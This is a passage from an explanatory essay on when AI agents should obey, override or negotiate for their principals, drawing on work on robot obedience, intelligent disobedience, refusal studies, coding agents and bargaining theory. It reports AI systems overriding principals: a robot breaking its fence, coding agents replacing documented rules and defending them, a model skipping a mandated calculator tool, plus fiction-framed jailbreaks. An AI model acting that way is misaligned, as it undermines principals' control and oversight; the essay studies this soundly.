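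Mill and the courts give an agent grounds to act without approval in an emergency, but not to act against the word of a principal who knows the facts. In these cases, the principal hasn't refused. The man on the bridge doesn't know about the danger, and the owner hadn't told the railway to leave the horse on the platform.

### Orders as evidence of preferences

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes a more ambitious argument, which applies even when the agent has heard a clear order. In the paper's model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions, and after each order the robot can take any of them.

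Each action has features, such as a flight's price and duration, and its value to the human is a weighted sum of those features. Only the human knows the weights, but she and the robot receive the same reward. She orders action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where Q(a) is the action's value to her and β, as in the off-switch game, measures how error-prone she is.

Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows its principal's order. They define the autonomy advantage as the expected value of what the robot does minus the expected value of what the principal ordered, so a robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero.

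The best possible robot treats every order as evidence about the principal's preferences and takes the action that looks best on average given its updated beliefs. On average, it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys, because obeying is always one of its options. It follows every order only if the principal is perfectly rational.

Suppose an assistant books flights for a principal who always prefers the same kind of seat, window or aisle, but clicks the wrong one 10% of the time. The assistant at first considers the two preferences equally likely. It follows her first order because that is the only evidence it has. If she orders the window twice and then the aisle, the odds are 9 to 1 that she prefers the window, so the assistant books the window. On the third flight, an assistant that reasons this way books the right seat 97.2% of the time, while one that always obeys does so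 90% of the time. After many flights, the first assistant almost always books the right seat, and it follows about 90% of her orders because that is how often they are right.

Milli and colleagues proved that this pattern holds for any robot whose estimate converges on the true weights. They also simulated it with 10 actions, 10 features and randomly drawn preferences. Their robot estimated the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that made the human's past orders most probable. It gained more reward than an obedient robot and became less obedient as it learned. Its eventual advantage was larger when the human made more mistakes, but it took longer to reach that advantage because the human's orders were poorer evidence.

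### What the robot's model leaves out

These results assume that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. Suppose instead that the airline customer never clicks the wrong seat, but on 10% of her trips her knee hurts and she orders the aisle so that she can stretch her leg. The assistant's model has no feature for this, so it can't distinguish her from a careless customer who prefers windows, however many orders she places. Once it has learned her supposed preference, it books the window on every trip and is wrong each time it disobeys. She gets the right seat 90% of the time, but would get it every time if the assistant simply obeyed.

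In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model was missing features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with superfluous features obeyed more than it would have with the true model, but it still eventually reached the maximum advantage over the always-obedient robot. Missing features lead a robot to mistake some of the human's reasons for errors, while extra features give it more ways to explain an order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

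A mistake about how often the principal errs can matter less. The maximum-likelihood robot takes the same actions whatever value it assumes for β, the parameter that describes how often she errs, because changing β rescales all the estimated weights without changing which action is best. The theoretically optimal robot's actions can depend on the assumed β, because it also relies on its starting beliefs, and β determines how far her orders can shift them.

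The main safeguard is a trial period in which the robot obeys every order. The maximum-likelihood robot, acting on its own estimates, will follow a first order if any set of weights would make the ordered action best. During the trial, it therefore treats each order as if it were the first and checks whether it would have followed it. If it would have followed nearly all of them, it starts acting on its own estimates. If not, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial of 10 orders, robots that lacked features did better with the check than without it, and robots with complete models did equally well either way.

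The check finds orders that make no sense under the model. Suppose one hotel scores low on every feature the robot tracks, another scores medium and a third scores high. No set of weights makes the medium hotel the best, so a customer who orders it probably cares about something the robot doesn't track. But the check would miss the painful knee, because an order for either seat makes sense on its own. The assistant would pass its trial and then start booking the wrong seat. It could avoid this by asking "Did you mean the aisle?", but the model doesn't include that option. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

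### Confidence in oneself and in the principal

An agent deciding whether to override has to judge both its own reliability and its principal's. Wängberg and colleagues, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, show how the two judgments combine when the agent can either act at once or let her decide. From their definitions, acting at once is better when

p₊(1 − r₊)g > p₋r₋ℓ.

Here p₊ is the agent's probability that the action is good, and g is the average gain if it is. Similarly, p₋ is the probability that the action is bad, and ℓ is the average loss if it is. The principal decides correctly with probability r₊ when the action is good and r₋ when it is bad. The left side is the value of the good actions she would block, and the right side is the harm she would prevent by blocking bad ones.

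In the trip example, the condition becomes 7(1 − r₊) > 6r₋. One principal approves nearly everything, so she judges 90% of good trips correctly but only 10% of bad ones. The left side is 0.7 and the right side is 0.6, so the assistant does slightly better by booking without her. Another principal is cautious and rejects half of the good trips and all of the bad ones. The left side is then 3.5 and the right side is 6, so the assistant should wait for her. Both principals are right about two-thirds of the time overall, so an agent that knows only how often its principal errs can't tell whether to book or wait.

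A principal can also be unreliable when decisions must be made quickly. Wängberg and his co-authors give the example of stock trading, where a person can't process the data in milliseconds. A trader who uses an automated system has usually told it in advance to trade without asking, though, so the system is using delegated discretion.

### Intelligent disobedience

Robotics researchers call the ability to disobey orders for the principal's sake "intelligent disobedience", a term from guide-dog training. A guide dog refuses to move if its handler tells it to go forward while a car is approaching. Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that artificial teammates need the same ability, and sets out a five-step procedure she developed with Peter Stone.

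The agent starts with standing goals, such as keeping its handler safe. It works out what she currently wants and how she plans to get it, then checks whether her plan fits both her current goals and the standing ones. If there is a conflict, the agent may propose another plan, ask what she meant or, if necessary, override her. For example, a guide robot might see that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing its handler can't manage. Suggesting another route while she still has time to choose serves her better than obeying now and refusing at the kerb.

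Mirsky also describes how disobedience changes as a machine gains autonomy. A robotic vacuum with little autonomy might refuse to keep cleaning when a small animal is in its path. A machine with more autonomy might take control temporarily, as a guide dog does when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle. A highly autonomous machine might break the limits people set for it. Her example is a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire.

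The difference between refusing and acting matters more than the machine's level of autonomy. If the vacuum refuses to continue, its owner can remove the animal or finish the floor herself, but nobody can undo a robot's action once it has carried explosives out of the building. Mirsky's scale can obscure this difference. At its lowest level of disobedience, she places a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. The checker is acting against the user's explicit decision, and the user may have made that decision because the odd wording was deliberate. It could have flagged the phrase again and left the text alone.

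Machines that take control from people currently do so mostly in navigation. Mirsky attributes this to clear goals, well-defined rules and reliable sensors, and considers the same behaviour riskier in surgery, education and mental health. She reports that machines now rarely break their own constraints. She recommends that researchers begin with agents whose aims fully match their teammates', set clear boundaries on what the agents may do alone, and leave ultimate control with human designers. Her case for disobedience therefore assumes that the agent shares its teammates' aims.

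More recent work focuses on how a machine should refuse. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that letting machines refuse commands is pointless unless they can give considered reasons, and that people should be able to overrule some refusals but not all. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) builds moral considerations into how an agent plans and carries out its tasks. It describes intelligent disobedience as pursuing the intent of the user's goal while preventing clearly undesirable or harmful outcomes.

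### How people rate refusals

In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked 54 people to judge how robots responded to dangerous requests. In one story, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate heavier than the robot's rated capacity. The robot lifts it anyway, refuses because it is worried that someone could get hurt, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly. Each participant read ten stories, each with one of the three responses chosen at random, and rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7.

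| Robot's response | Average trust rating |
| --- | --- |
| Complies | 2.84 |
| Refuses and expresses concern | 6.11 |
| Refuses and offers a safer alternative | 6.20 |

Participants judged the refusal that offered an alternative to be the safest response, and the refusal that expressed concern to be the most empathetic. Ratings for complying and refusing differed greatly, but every request in the study was clearly risky, so the ratings can't show how people react when a robot refuses something harmless. No robot ignored the order and did something else on its own initiative. The participants were mostly young people in Ukraine, with an average age of 22.

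Kuzmenko and Shvai used the ratings to help build a simulation in which a robot receives a series of commands, some of them risky, and sees only a noisy estimate of the risk. It can comply, refuse in one of four ways, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. A robot that always complied caused harm on 70% of risky commands. One that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold caused harm on 26%. Robots that learned by trial and error caused harm on less than 2% when tested with the kinds of simulated people they had trained with.

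The trained robots did worse with unfamiliar people and under altered conditions, such as noisier risk estimates. They caused harm more often, on 8% to 11% of risky commands, even though they also refused far more often. Simulated trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from above 0.9 to about 0.5. These results are a reason to be cautious about relying on a robot's judgment outside the conditions of its training.

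The robot also performed worse when it couldn't ask for clarification or propose alternatives. In familiar conditions, a standard trained robot's harm rate rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and its F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.46. The F1 score combines the share of the robot's refusals that were justified with the share of cases justifying refusal in which it refused. Much of the benefit in this simulation therefore came from talking to the person. However, the simulated people follow formulas, and the vignette study didn't test clarification or an alternative offered without a refusal.

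### Instructions that leave out what matters

A principal's instruction may be sensible but leave out something important. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 records of people working with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later turned out to be necessary. The agent could have inferred from the project itself 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

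Their running example is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so the agent has to learn it from the logs rather than by asking her.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five requirements that an agent can discover from the project's code, records or behaviour, and the opening instruction covers at most two. After each unsuccessful attempt, a simulated user describes something that went wrong, such as a double charge, and gives a new instruction. Each model worked under three conditions: with the full requirements, with the partial instruction and a prompt to treat it as evidence, and with the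 partial instruction and a prompt to carry it out literally.

When given full requirements, eight frontier models completed between 61% and 83% of the tasks. When given only the partial instruction, their success on the first attempt fell by 53 to 67 percentage points, with GPT-5.6-Sol dropping from 64% to 11%, even though the prompt encouraged them to look further. Models still met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt when they treated the instruction as evidence than when they followed it literally. This advantage remained after four attempts.

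This is good evidence that literal compliance can serve a principal badly, but we can learn little from it about overriding her. The shop owner asked for a retry module and never told the agent to leave double charges alone, so an agent that prevents them is interpreting her instruction sensibly, and it can tell her what it found. In these tasks, the project also always contains the right answer, whereas the records in ordinary work may be incomplete or ambiguous.

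### The agent that is confidently wrong

An agent may be confident enough to override its principal and still be wrong. Liu and colleagues identified the main cause of each of 100 failed attempts at the partial-instruction tasks. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with its own rule, which it defended through later attempts. In only 10, the agent followed the owner's mistaken belief despite records that contradicted it. The prompt had encouraged these agents to think beyond the instruction, so the proportions might differ for other agents.

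An agent also has a statistical reason to be wary of its own confidence. It overrides its principal only when they disagree, and it is less reliable in those cases than in general. Suppose one of two options is right, the principal picks it 90% of the time, and the agent's errors are independent of hers.

| How often the agent is right overall | How often they disagree | How often the agent is right when they disagree |
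| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 10.8% | 92% |
| 95% | 14% | 68% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 80% | 26% | 31% |

An agent that is right 95% of the time is right in only about two-thirds of its disagreements with this principal. If wrongly overriding her does three times as much damage as wrongly deferring, the agent should override only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, so it should defer here even though it is the better judge overall. An agent that is right 80% of the time but thinks it is right 95% of the time will expect to be right in about two-thirds of these disagreements, when it is actually right in fewer than a third.

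An agent can get the right answer and still miss the point of an instruction. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a model that does simple arithmetic itself, although it was instructed to use a calculator tool. The developer may have required the tool because she wanted a record of each calculation or knew the model would occasionally make mistakes, so the shortcut isn't necessarily an improvement even when the answer is correct. The proposed remedy is for developers to state which instructions are mandatory and which are only guidance. The agent then has discretion where the developer wants it to, and doesn't have to guess which instructions it may ignore.

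Other people can exploit an agent's willingness to disobey. Mirsky points out that users already get language models to bypass safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction. If an agent can override its instructions, someone could similarly persuade it to override its safeguards, so she calls for a second layer of protection around the ability to disobey.

These problems are a much weaker objection to refusing an order than to acting against it, because a principal whose agent refuses can still get the work done some other way. If the agent explains why it refused, she also learns that they disagree, whereas quietly doing something different would hide the disagreement from her.

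Refusing can also be dangerous. A surgical robot that stops halfway through a procedure could injure the patient, and a guide dog that only ever refused to move would leave its handler standing in front of a car. An agent has the strongest case for acting on its own when stopping is dangerous and there is no time to talk, as in Mill's bridge example. Even then, it needs good evidence of the danger and should do no more than it must to get the person to safety.

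## The case for negotiating only when it pays

The arguments for deferring and for overriding mostly assume that the agent wants what its principal wants. Choosing when to negotiate matters most when the two sides want different terms, as when an agent buys something for its principal or settles its own fee with her. Failed negotiations can leave both sides worse off than if they had never negotiated, so an agent sometimes does better by accepting the terms offered or going without a deal.

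### The entry rule

Let q be the chance that talks end in agreement, and let G be the average improvement that an agreement would bring over not negotiating. Let k be the cost of the talks and L the loss from an impasse, again compared with not negotiating. Negotiating is worthwhile when

qG > k + (1 − q)L.

Suppose an assistant is ordering office chairs and can either pay the listed price or ask for a discount. A discount would save $200 on average, and negotiating would take $40 worth of time. If the talks fail, the supplier will stop offering free delivery, which is worth $100. With a 60% chance of agreement, the assistant expects to gain $120 and lose $80 ($40 in time and $40 in expected delivery charges), so it should ask. With a 40% chance, it expects to gain $80 and lose $100, so it should pay the listed price. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of agreement is about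 47%.

If failed talks merely return the assistant to the listed price, the loss L is zero, and even a small chance of a discount can justify asking. But the average gain G also has to include bad agreements. Someone who fears an impasse may accept worse terms than he had before the talks began. If that happens often enough, G is negative, and even a certain agreement would not justify negotiating.

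### Bargaining with private values

Both q and G depend on what the other side wants, which the agent can't see. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson's 1983 model, which Ausubel and colleagues describe, shows how to calculate them. A buyer values an item at v and a seller can supply it at cost s. Each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other, and each side knows only its own. They submit prices at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

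Both sides have a reason to misstate their values. A higher bid makes a trade more likely, but it also raises the price in trades the buyer would have made anyway. In the model's linear equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, a seller with value s asks 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12.

The buyer's half of this is easy to check. The seller's asks are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12, so a buyer who bids b trades with probability 1.5(b − 1/4). If he raises his bid slightly, by ε, he wins an extra trade with probability 1.5ε and earns v − b on it, but he pays ε/2 more on all his other trades. These balance when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12.

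With these prices, the two sides trade only when v exceeds s by at least 1/4. A seller with a cost of 0.3 asks 0.45. A buyer with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.48, and they trade at about 0.47. A buyer with a value of 0.5 bids about 0.42, so there is no trade, although both would have gained at any price between 0.3 and 0.5.

If every beneficial trade took place, the two sides together would gain 1/6 on average. In the linear equilibrium they gain 9/64, or 84% of that. They miss 7 in 16 of the beneficial trades, but those are the ones with the least to gain.

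### Why a better procedure doesn't help

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the problem extends beyond this way of submitting prices. If each side's value is private and nobody can be sure that a trade would benefit both, no procedure secures every beneficial trade unless it forces people to take part or uses outside money.

Ausubel and his co-authors prove this by starting with a procedure that secures every beneficial trade. Each side reports its value, and whenever v exceeds s, the buyer pays s and the seller receives v. Each side gets the entire gain, v − s. Neither can profit by lying, because its report affects whether they trade but not the price it pays or receives. But an outsider has to supply the missing v − s, which averages 1/6 per meeting.

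The organiser can't cover the deficit by charging people to take part. A buyer with a value near 0 and a seller with a cost near 1 both expect to gain almost nothing from the procedure, so they would refuse to pay any fee, and the organiser can't exempt them because it doesn't know who they are. Any other procedure that secures every beneficial trade and gives people no reason to lie must leave each side with the same expected payoffs, apart from a fixed fee, so it has the same deficit.

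The best a voluntary procedure can do in this example without outside money is to complete only the trades worth at least 1/4. The linear equilibrium already does this, and it yields 9/64.

The theorem doesn't apply when everyone knows that a trade would benefit both sides. If the seller's cost never exceeds 0.4 and the buyer's value never falls below 0.6, they can always trade at 0.5 without haggling. Competition also helps. In a market with m buyers and m sellers, the amount by which traders misstate their values shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and the lost gains from trade shrink in proportion to 1/m². An agent may therefore do more for its principal by finding a busier market than by haggling harder with one seller.

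Bargaining is harder when only one side knows how good the item is. Suppose a used car is worth s to its owner, who knows s, and 1.5 times as much to a buyer, who knows only that s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Some price would always benefit both. But if the buyer offers a price p, only owners with s below p accept, so the average car he gets is worth p/2 to its owner and 0.75p to him, and he loses money on average at every price. Ausubel and his co-authors show that no voluntary, self-financing procedure produces any trade in this case. Under the entry rule, the buyer should stay away if negotiating has even a small cost.

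### What it takes to enter

In the linear equilibrium, a buyer with a value v above 1/4 trades with probability v − 1/4 and gains (v − 1/4)/2 on average when he does, so his expected gain is (v − 1/4)²/2. If an impasse costs him nothing but taking part costs 0.05, the entry rule requires (v − 1/4)²/2 to exceed 0.05. As long as the seller prices as before, only buyers with values above about 0.57 should enter.

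Suppose an agent bidding for someone else doesn't know v, its principal's value for the item, but thinks it is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. The agent's expected gain from any given bid is linear in v, so its best bid is the one it would make if v were the average, 0.6. Its expected gain is then 0.061. If it learns v before bidding, it expects to gain 0.011 when v is 0.4 and 0.151 when v is 0.8, an average of 0.081. The information is therefore worth 0.02, which is half the variance of v under the agent's beliefs.

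The same information is worth about 0.039 when entry costs 0.05. An agent that doesn't know its principal's value enters and expects to gain 0.011 after paying the entry cost. An informed agent enters only when her value is 0.8, and expects to gain 0.051 on average. Knowing what the principal wants helps the agent bid and keeps it out of talks she would not have thought worth the money.

The threshold of 0.57 holds only if the seller ignores what a buyer's entry reveals. If she knows that buyers pay to take part, she can infer that any buyer who enters has a value above 0.57 and will bid at least 0.46. A seller with a cost of 0 can then raise her price from 0.25 to 0.46 without losing a sale. Once low-cost sellers do this, a buyer at the threshold expects to gain only 0.033, which doesn't cover his fee, so he stays out. Sellers can then infer that the remaining buyers value the item even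 more highly, and raise their prices again.

These adjustments lead to a new equilibrium in which only buyers with values above about 0.64 enter, and every seller with a cost below 0.39 asks about 0.51. Buyers with values between 0.57 and 0.64 would have gained from entering at the old prices, but they now stay out because entering would show that they are eager. An agent that starts negotiating only when its principal badly wants something faces the same problem if the other side knows it does this.

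Both sides also have to be willing to walk away. In 7 out of 32 meetings, the bargainers can tell from the two prices that a trade would benefit both by less than 1/4, but the procedure still forbids it. Ausubel and his co-authors point out that the bargainers then have every reason to keep talking. But if they expect a second chance, they have more reason to misstate their values the first time, and even informal conversation beforehand may upset the equilibrium.

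### Trading now, waiting or leaving

Real bargainers can usually make several offers. *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs* (Cramton, 1991) models a buyer and a seller who alternate offers until one accepts or leaves. Both know that the seller's cost is zero, but only the buyer knows how much he values the good. Delay hurts them both because they value a gain less the later it comes (discounting) and because they pay a running cost, such as a negotiator's hourly fee, for as long as the talks last.

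Discounting makes waiting informative about a buyer's value. If delay reduces the value of a gain by 1% a day, a buyer who stands to gain $1,000 loses $10 by waiting a day, while one who stands to gain $100 loses $1. A buyer with a low value can therefore wait longer, and when he does, the seller has reason to believe his value is low. A running cost alone doesn't separate buyers this way, since they all pay the same amount per day. In an earlier model by Motty Perry that had only running costs, the side with the lower cost made a single offer, and the other side accepted it or left.

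With both kinds of cost, the buyer may trade at once, wait, or leave at once. Suppose his value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two sides have equal running costs that are large compared with discounting. The seller then opens by asking 1/3.

| Buyer's value | What he does |
| --- | --- |
| Above 2/3 | Accepts immediately |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Waits, then offers half his value, which the seller accepts |
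| Below 1/3 | Leaves immediately |

A buyer with a value of 0.5 waits until he has spent about 0.08, buys the item for 0.25 and nets about 0.17. A buyer with a value of 0.3 would have to spend about 0.18 before the seller believed him, which is more than the 0.15 he would gain from the purchase. He leaves without making an offer, even though the item is worth something to him and nothing to the seller.

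If discounting is the only cost, nobody leaves, but delay destroys 18.7% of the possible gains. As running costs grow, the total loss rises only to 22.2%, because talks become shorter and more buyers leave at the start, since they already know how the talks would go. Cramton notes that if the seller's cost were private too, a buyer might have to bargain for a while before learning that he should stop.

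When running costs differ, the side with the lower cost gets a larger share, and a correction that Cramton published in 1993 shows that this advantage is greatest in small deals. If both sides know the buyer's value B, the seller's share of the gain is

1/2 + (c_B − c_S)/(2rB),

where c_B and c_S are the running costs of the buyer and the seller, and r is the discount rate. If r is 0.1 and the buyer's cost is 0.02 higher, the seller gets 60% of a gain of 1 but 70% of a gain of 0.5.

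A high running cost can occasionally help. Cramton suggests that a seller might hire an expensive agent to bargain for her so that the buyer believes her threat to leave if he refuses her offer.

The model assumes that the seller won't improve her offer while she waits for a reply, although she would often like to. Cramton accepts this as a fair criticism. One defence is that a seller who gave in would lose her reputation for toughness, but he admits that reputation arguments can support many other outcomes too.

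### When costs prevent a good agreement

Two sides can miss a deal that would benefit both even when neither has private information. *Costly Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Anderlini and Felli, 1999) models two sides who know everything about each other and take turns making offers on how to divide a surplus of 1. Before each round, each side decides whether to pay a fixed cost to take part, and the round takes place only if both pay. The cost could be what a person would have earned by spending the time elsewhere.

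Suppose each side has to pay 0.35 per round to negotiate and values a gain one round later at 90% of the same gain now. An immediate agreement would leave them with 0.3 in total after both had paid, yet neither ever pays, so they never agree.

The reason is that both sides have already paid to turn up by the time either makes an offer. The side making the offer can ignore the other's 0.35 and needs to give it only as much as it could get by refusing and meeting again. That is at most the whole 0.3 in the next round, which is worth 0.27 now. A side that expects at most 0.27 will not pay 0.35 to turn up.

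Anderlini and Felli prove that an agreement is possible only if

δ_A(1 − c_A − c_B) ≥ c_A and δ_B(1 − c_A − c_B) ≥ c_B,

where c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs and δ_A and δ_B measure their patience. With equal costs and δ = 0.9, each side's cost can be at most 0.32. Even if both sides were perfectly patient, it could be at most one third of the surplus.

In the entry rule, G therefore has to be the share an agent will actually get once both sides have paid, and here that share is too small to justify entering. Two agents who each expected half of the surplus would compare 0.5 with 0.35 and wrongly decide to enter. A binding promise to split the surplus equally, made before either side pays, would solve the problem and leave each with 0.15.

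Low costs don't guarantee an agreement either. If each side expects the other to stay away, neither has a reason to attend, so never meeting is an equilibrium whatever the costs. If the talks have a fixed final round, that is the only equilibrium. The side replying in the final round would get nothing, so it wouldn't attend. Nobody could then gain by refusing an offer in the round before, so the side replying in that round would also get nothing and stay away, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

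Anderlini and Felli go further and argue that chances to renegotiate make matters worse. In their model, people show up to bargain only because they expect to be punished later if they don't, even though the punishment hurts both sides. If the two sides are likely enough to forget the past and start afresh, the threat no longer works and they never agree. This result depends on an unusual assumption about memory, so it is weaker evidence about real bargaining than the point about costs already paid.

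### How well people choose their negotiations

The entry rule is useful only if people can estimate its inputs. *Knowing When to Ask* (Exley, Niederle and Vesterlund, 2020) tested this in the laboratory, in response to the popular advice that women should negotiate their pay more often. Women who negotiate tend to gain, but that could be because they choose the right occasions.

The researchers ran the experiment with 292 students at Stanford and repeated it with 398 participants at the University of Pittsburgh. Half of the participants played workers and half played firms. Workers contributed $10, $15 or $20 to a joint revenue and firms contributed $20 or $25, depending on how well they did on a short task. The computer then suggested a wage equal to the worker's contribution plus a random amount of −$4, −$2, $0 or $2.

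Workers in the Choice treatment could accept the suggested wage or negotiate, while those in the Always treatment had to negotiate. In a negotiation, the worker and the firm had three minutes to exchange anonymous messages and make offers. If they failed to agree, the worker received the suggested wage and the firm the rest, and each lost $5. A worker who hoped to gain $2 from an agreement therefore needed at least a 71% chance of reaching one to break even. Each worker did this ten times.

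At Stanford, women in the Choice treatment entered 66% of negotiations. They gained from 74% of these and lost from 13%, with an average profit of $1.45 over the suggested wage. When women had to negotiate every time, they made gains no more often, and the share of all opportunities that ended in a loss rose from 9% to 33%. The good results in the Choice treatment therefore don't show that women should negotiate more. The extra losses came from women agreeing to less than the suggested wage, which they would do to avoid the $5 penalty. Impasses became slightly rarer.

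Men chose to negotiate 74% of the time. They gained from 71% of those negotiations and lost from 19%, with an average profit of $1.12. When they had to negotiate every time, their losses rose from 14% to 25% of all opportunities, while their gains barely changed, from 53% to 54%. Exley and colleagues found no evidence that men were better than women at knowing when to negotiate.

The table gives their estimates of how the Always treatment changed workers' results, after adjusting for differences such as the size of the bonus.

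| Workers | Share of rounds with a gain | Share of rounds with a loss | Average profit per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women, Stanford | No change | +24 points | −$0.44 |
| Men, Stanford | −1 point | +11 points | −$0.03 |
| Women, Pittsburgh | −7 points | +20 points | −$0.52 |
| Men, Pittsburgh | −3 points | +18 points | −$0.21 |

All four increases in losses are statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the changes in gains is. The only significant change in average profit is the one for women at Pittsburgh. But when the suggested wage was at least as high as the worker's contribution, having to negotiate significantly reduced average profits for both sexes at both universities.

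Workers were choosing well partly because they considered the bonus. When the suggested wage was below their contribution, women at Stanford negotiated 88% of the time and men 97%. When it was equal or higher, the figures were 44% and 55%. In the Nash bargaining solution, the bonus shouldn't matter, because an impasse costs both sides the same $5 whatever the suggested wage. In practice, each extra dollar of bonus reduced workers' profits by about 50 cents when they had to negotiate. Workers could appeal to fairness only if they asked for no more than they had contributed.

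The Stanford women who had to negotiate every time still earned about 50 cents a round more than they would have by always accepting the suggested wage, so the results don't show that negotiating was bad in general. Choosing when to negotiate was even better.

### Pushing other people to negotiate

Exley and her co-authors also asked whether outsiders would respect such choices. They told 399 people online about a worker who would soon face a similar decision, and offered each a 50-cent bonus. Anyone who gave up half of it could make sure the worker had to negotiate. The worker would know the suggested wage before deciding, but the outsider would not.

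When the worker was a woman, 55% of outsiders paid to take away her choice of whether to negotiate, compared with about 32% when the worker was a man. In a companion experiment, workers who had the choice avoided 68% of negotiations and were better off for it. The outsiders probably meant well, since they had nothing to gain, but they overrode someone who had better information.

### From the laboratory to the job market

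Workers in these experiments had advantages that job applicants lack. They knew what they contributed, what they would get without negotiating and how much an impasse would cost. They also knew they were allowed to negotiate, and the firm didn't know who they were. Exley and her co-authors gave workers these advantages on purpose, and they accept that women elsewhere might avoid profitable negotiations if they underestimate their contribution.

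Job applicants do seem to misjudge some aspects of negotiating. In a survey reported in *Pushing the Envelope* (Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia, 2025), workers saw large risks in negotiating, including that the employer would withdraw the offer. In two field experiments with over 3,100 job seekers in the American technology sector, Cullen and colleagues found that light encouragement made people more likely to negotiate and increased their pay gains. According to Perez-Truglia, many had held back because they didn't know whether employers were open to bargaining, and the encouragement worked best on those who had underestimated how common negotiation is.

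The trade publication HR Dive reports that coaching people in how to negotiate had no meaningful effect on how often they tried. Most of the 117 academics the researchers surveyed had predicted that coaching would work better than encouragement. Uncertainty about the other side was apparently a bigger obstacle than lack of skill. Cortés, French and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Gender Differences in Negotiations and Labor Market Outcomes* that business students became more willing to negotiate after learning how often their peers did so and how much it changed their earnings.

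These findings are compatible with the laboratory results. The job seekers who were encouraged to negotiate could still decide for themselves, unlike workers in the Always treatment. The laboratory workers chose well because they had good information, and the job seekers chose better once they knew more. An agent in an unfamiliar market is more like the job seekers, so it should find out how the other side usually responds before deciding that negotiating isn't worth the risk.

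The field experiments ran from May 2023 to February 2025, before the job market weakened, and employers with more applicants to choose from may be less willing to bargain. Encouragement to negotiate appeared to increase women's attempts and successful raises by 16.8%, but women made up only 20% of the sample, and UCLA Anderson Review reports that the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the 16.8% figure.

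Neither kind of study shows what happens when the other side adapts. In the laboratory, a computer set the suggested wage at random, so it couldn't respond to an applicant's habits. An employer who learned that certain applicants seldom negotiate could open with a lower offer. Not negotiating would then cost those applicants more than the entry rule implies, because the rule considers each negotiation separately. An agent that deals with the same supplier every month therefore has more reason to bargain than one that will deal with it only once.

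### One bargain instead of thirty

People can also reduce the burden of negotiating by doing it less often. In *Costs of Implementation*, Maciejovsky and Wernerfelt (2009) had pairs of students bargain over up to 30 items in a row. Both students knew the buyer's value and the seller's cost for the current item. At any point, they could pool the remaining bargains by agreeing on one price for all the remaining items. Pooling sometimes committed them to trading items that cost the seller more than they were worth to the buyer, so it could reduce their joint earnings. The experimenters didn't charge for bargaining, so the only benefit of pooling was having to bargain less.

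The researchers ran seven versions with 16 pairs in each, 224 students in all.

| Version | Expected loss from pooling, as a share of the total gains | Pairs that pooled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every trade beneficial | None | 12 of 16 |
| A few bad trades | 0.33% | 9 of 16 |
| More bad trades | 1.78% | 3 of 16 |
| More bad trades, bargaining face to face | 1.78% | 10 of 16 |
| Every trade beneficial, stakes six times higher | None | 8 of 16 |
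| Every trade beneficial, only five items at higher stakes | None | 1 of 16 |
| A few bad trades, no time saved by pooling | 0.33% | 9 of 16 |

Pairs pooled less often when they were likely to lose more by pooling, which suggests they weighed the loss against the effort of bargaining. Time doesn't seem to have been the main part of that effort, because just as many pairs pooled when everyone had to stay until the end. Pooling was much more common when pairs met face to face, so they probably pooled partly to avoid the discomfort of haggling in person. Before pooling, these pairs had also made more offers per item than pairs that never pooled.

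Pooling reduced a pair's expected joint earnings by only about 16 cents in the version with more bad trades, and people might tolerate far more haggling to protect a salary. Some pairs also may not have noticed the loss. Still, the experiment shows that the cost k in the entry rule can matter even when nobody is paying for a negotiator or missing other work.

Maciejovsky and Wernerfelt connect their results to employment. An employee and a manager usually agree on a salary instead of a price for each task, and the manager then assigns the tasks, some of which may not be worth doing. Similarly, a principal who lets her portfolio manager decide every trade below $50,000 saves effort but accepts that he will make some trades she would have refused. The experiment suggests that such arrangements suit small, numerous decisions, since pairs pooled less often when the stakes were higher and almost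 never when they had only five bargains to make.

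## When asking or objecting is worth the interruption

An agent that wants what its principal wants can speak to her without worrying that she will exploit what it tells her, but it should consider her time. She must stop what she is doing, read the question and think about it, and her answer may come late or be wrong. The agent should speak up when it expects the conversation to improve the decision enough to justify interrupting her.

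### Doing nothing, asking and acting

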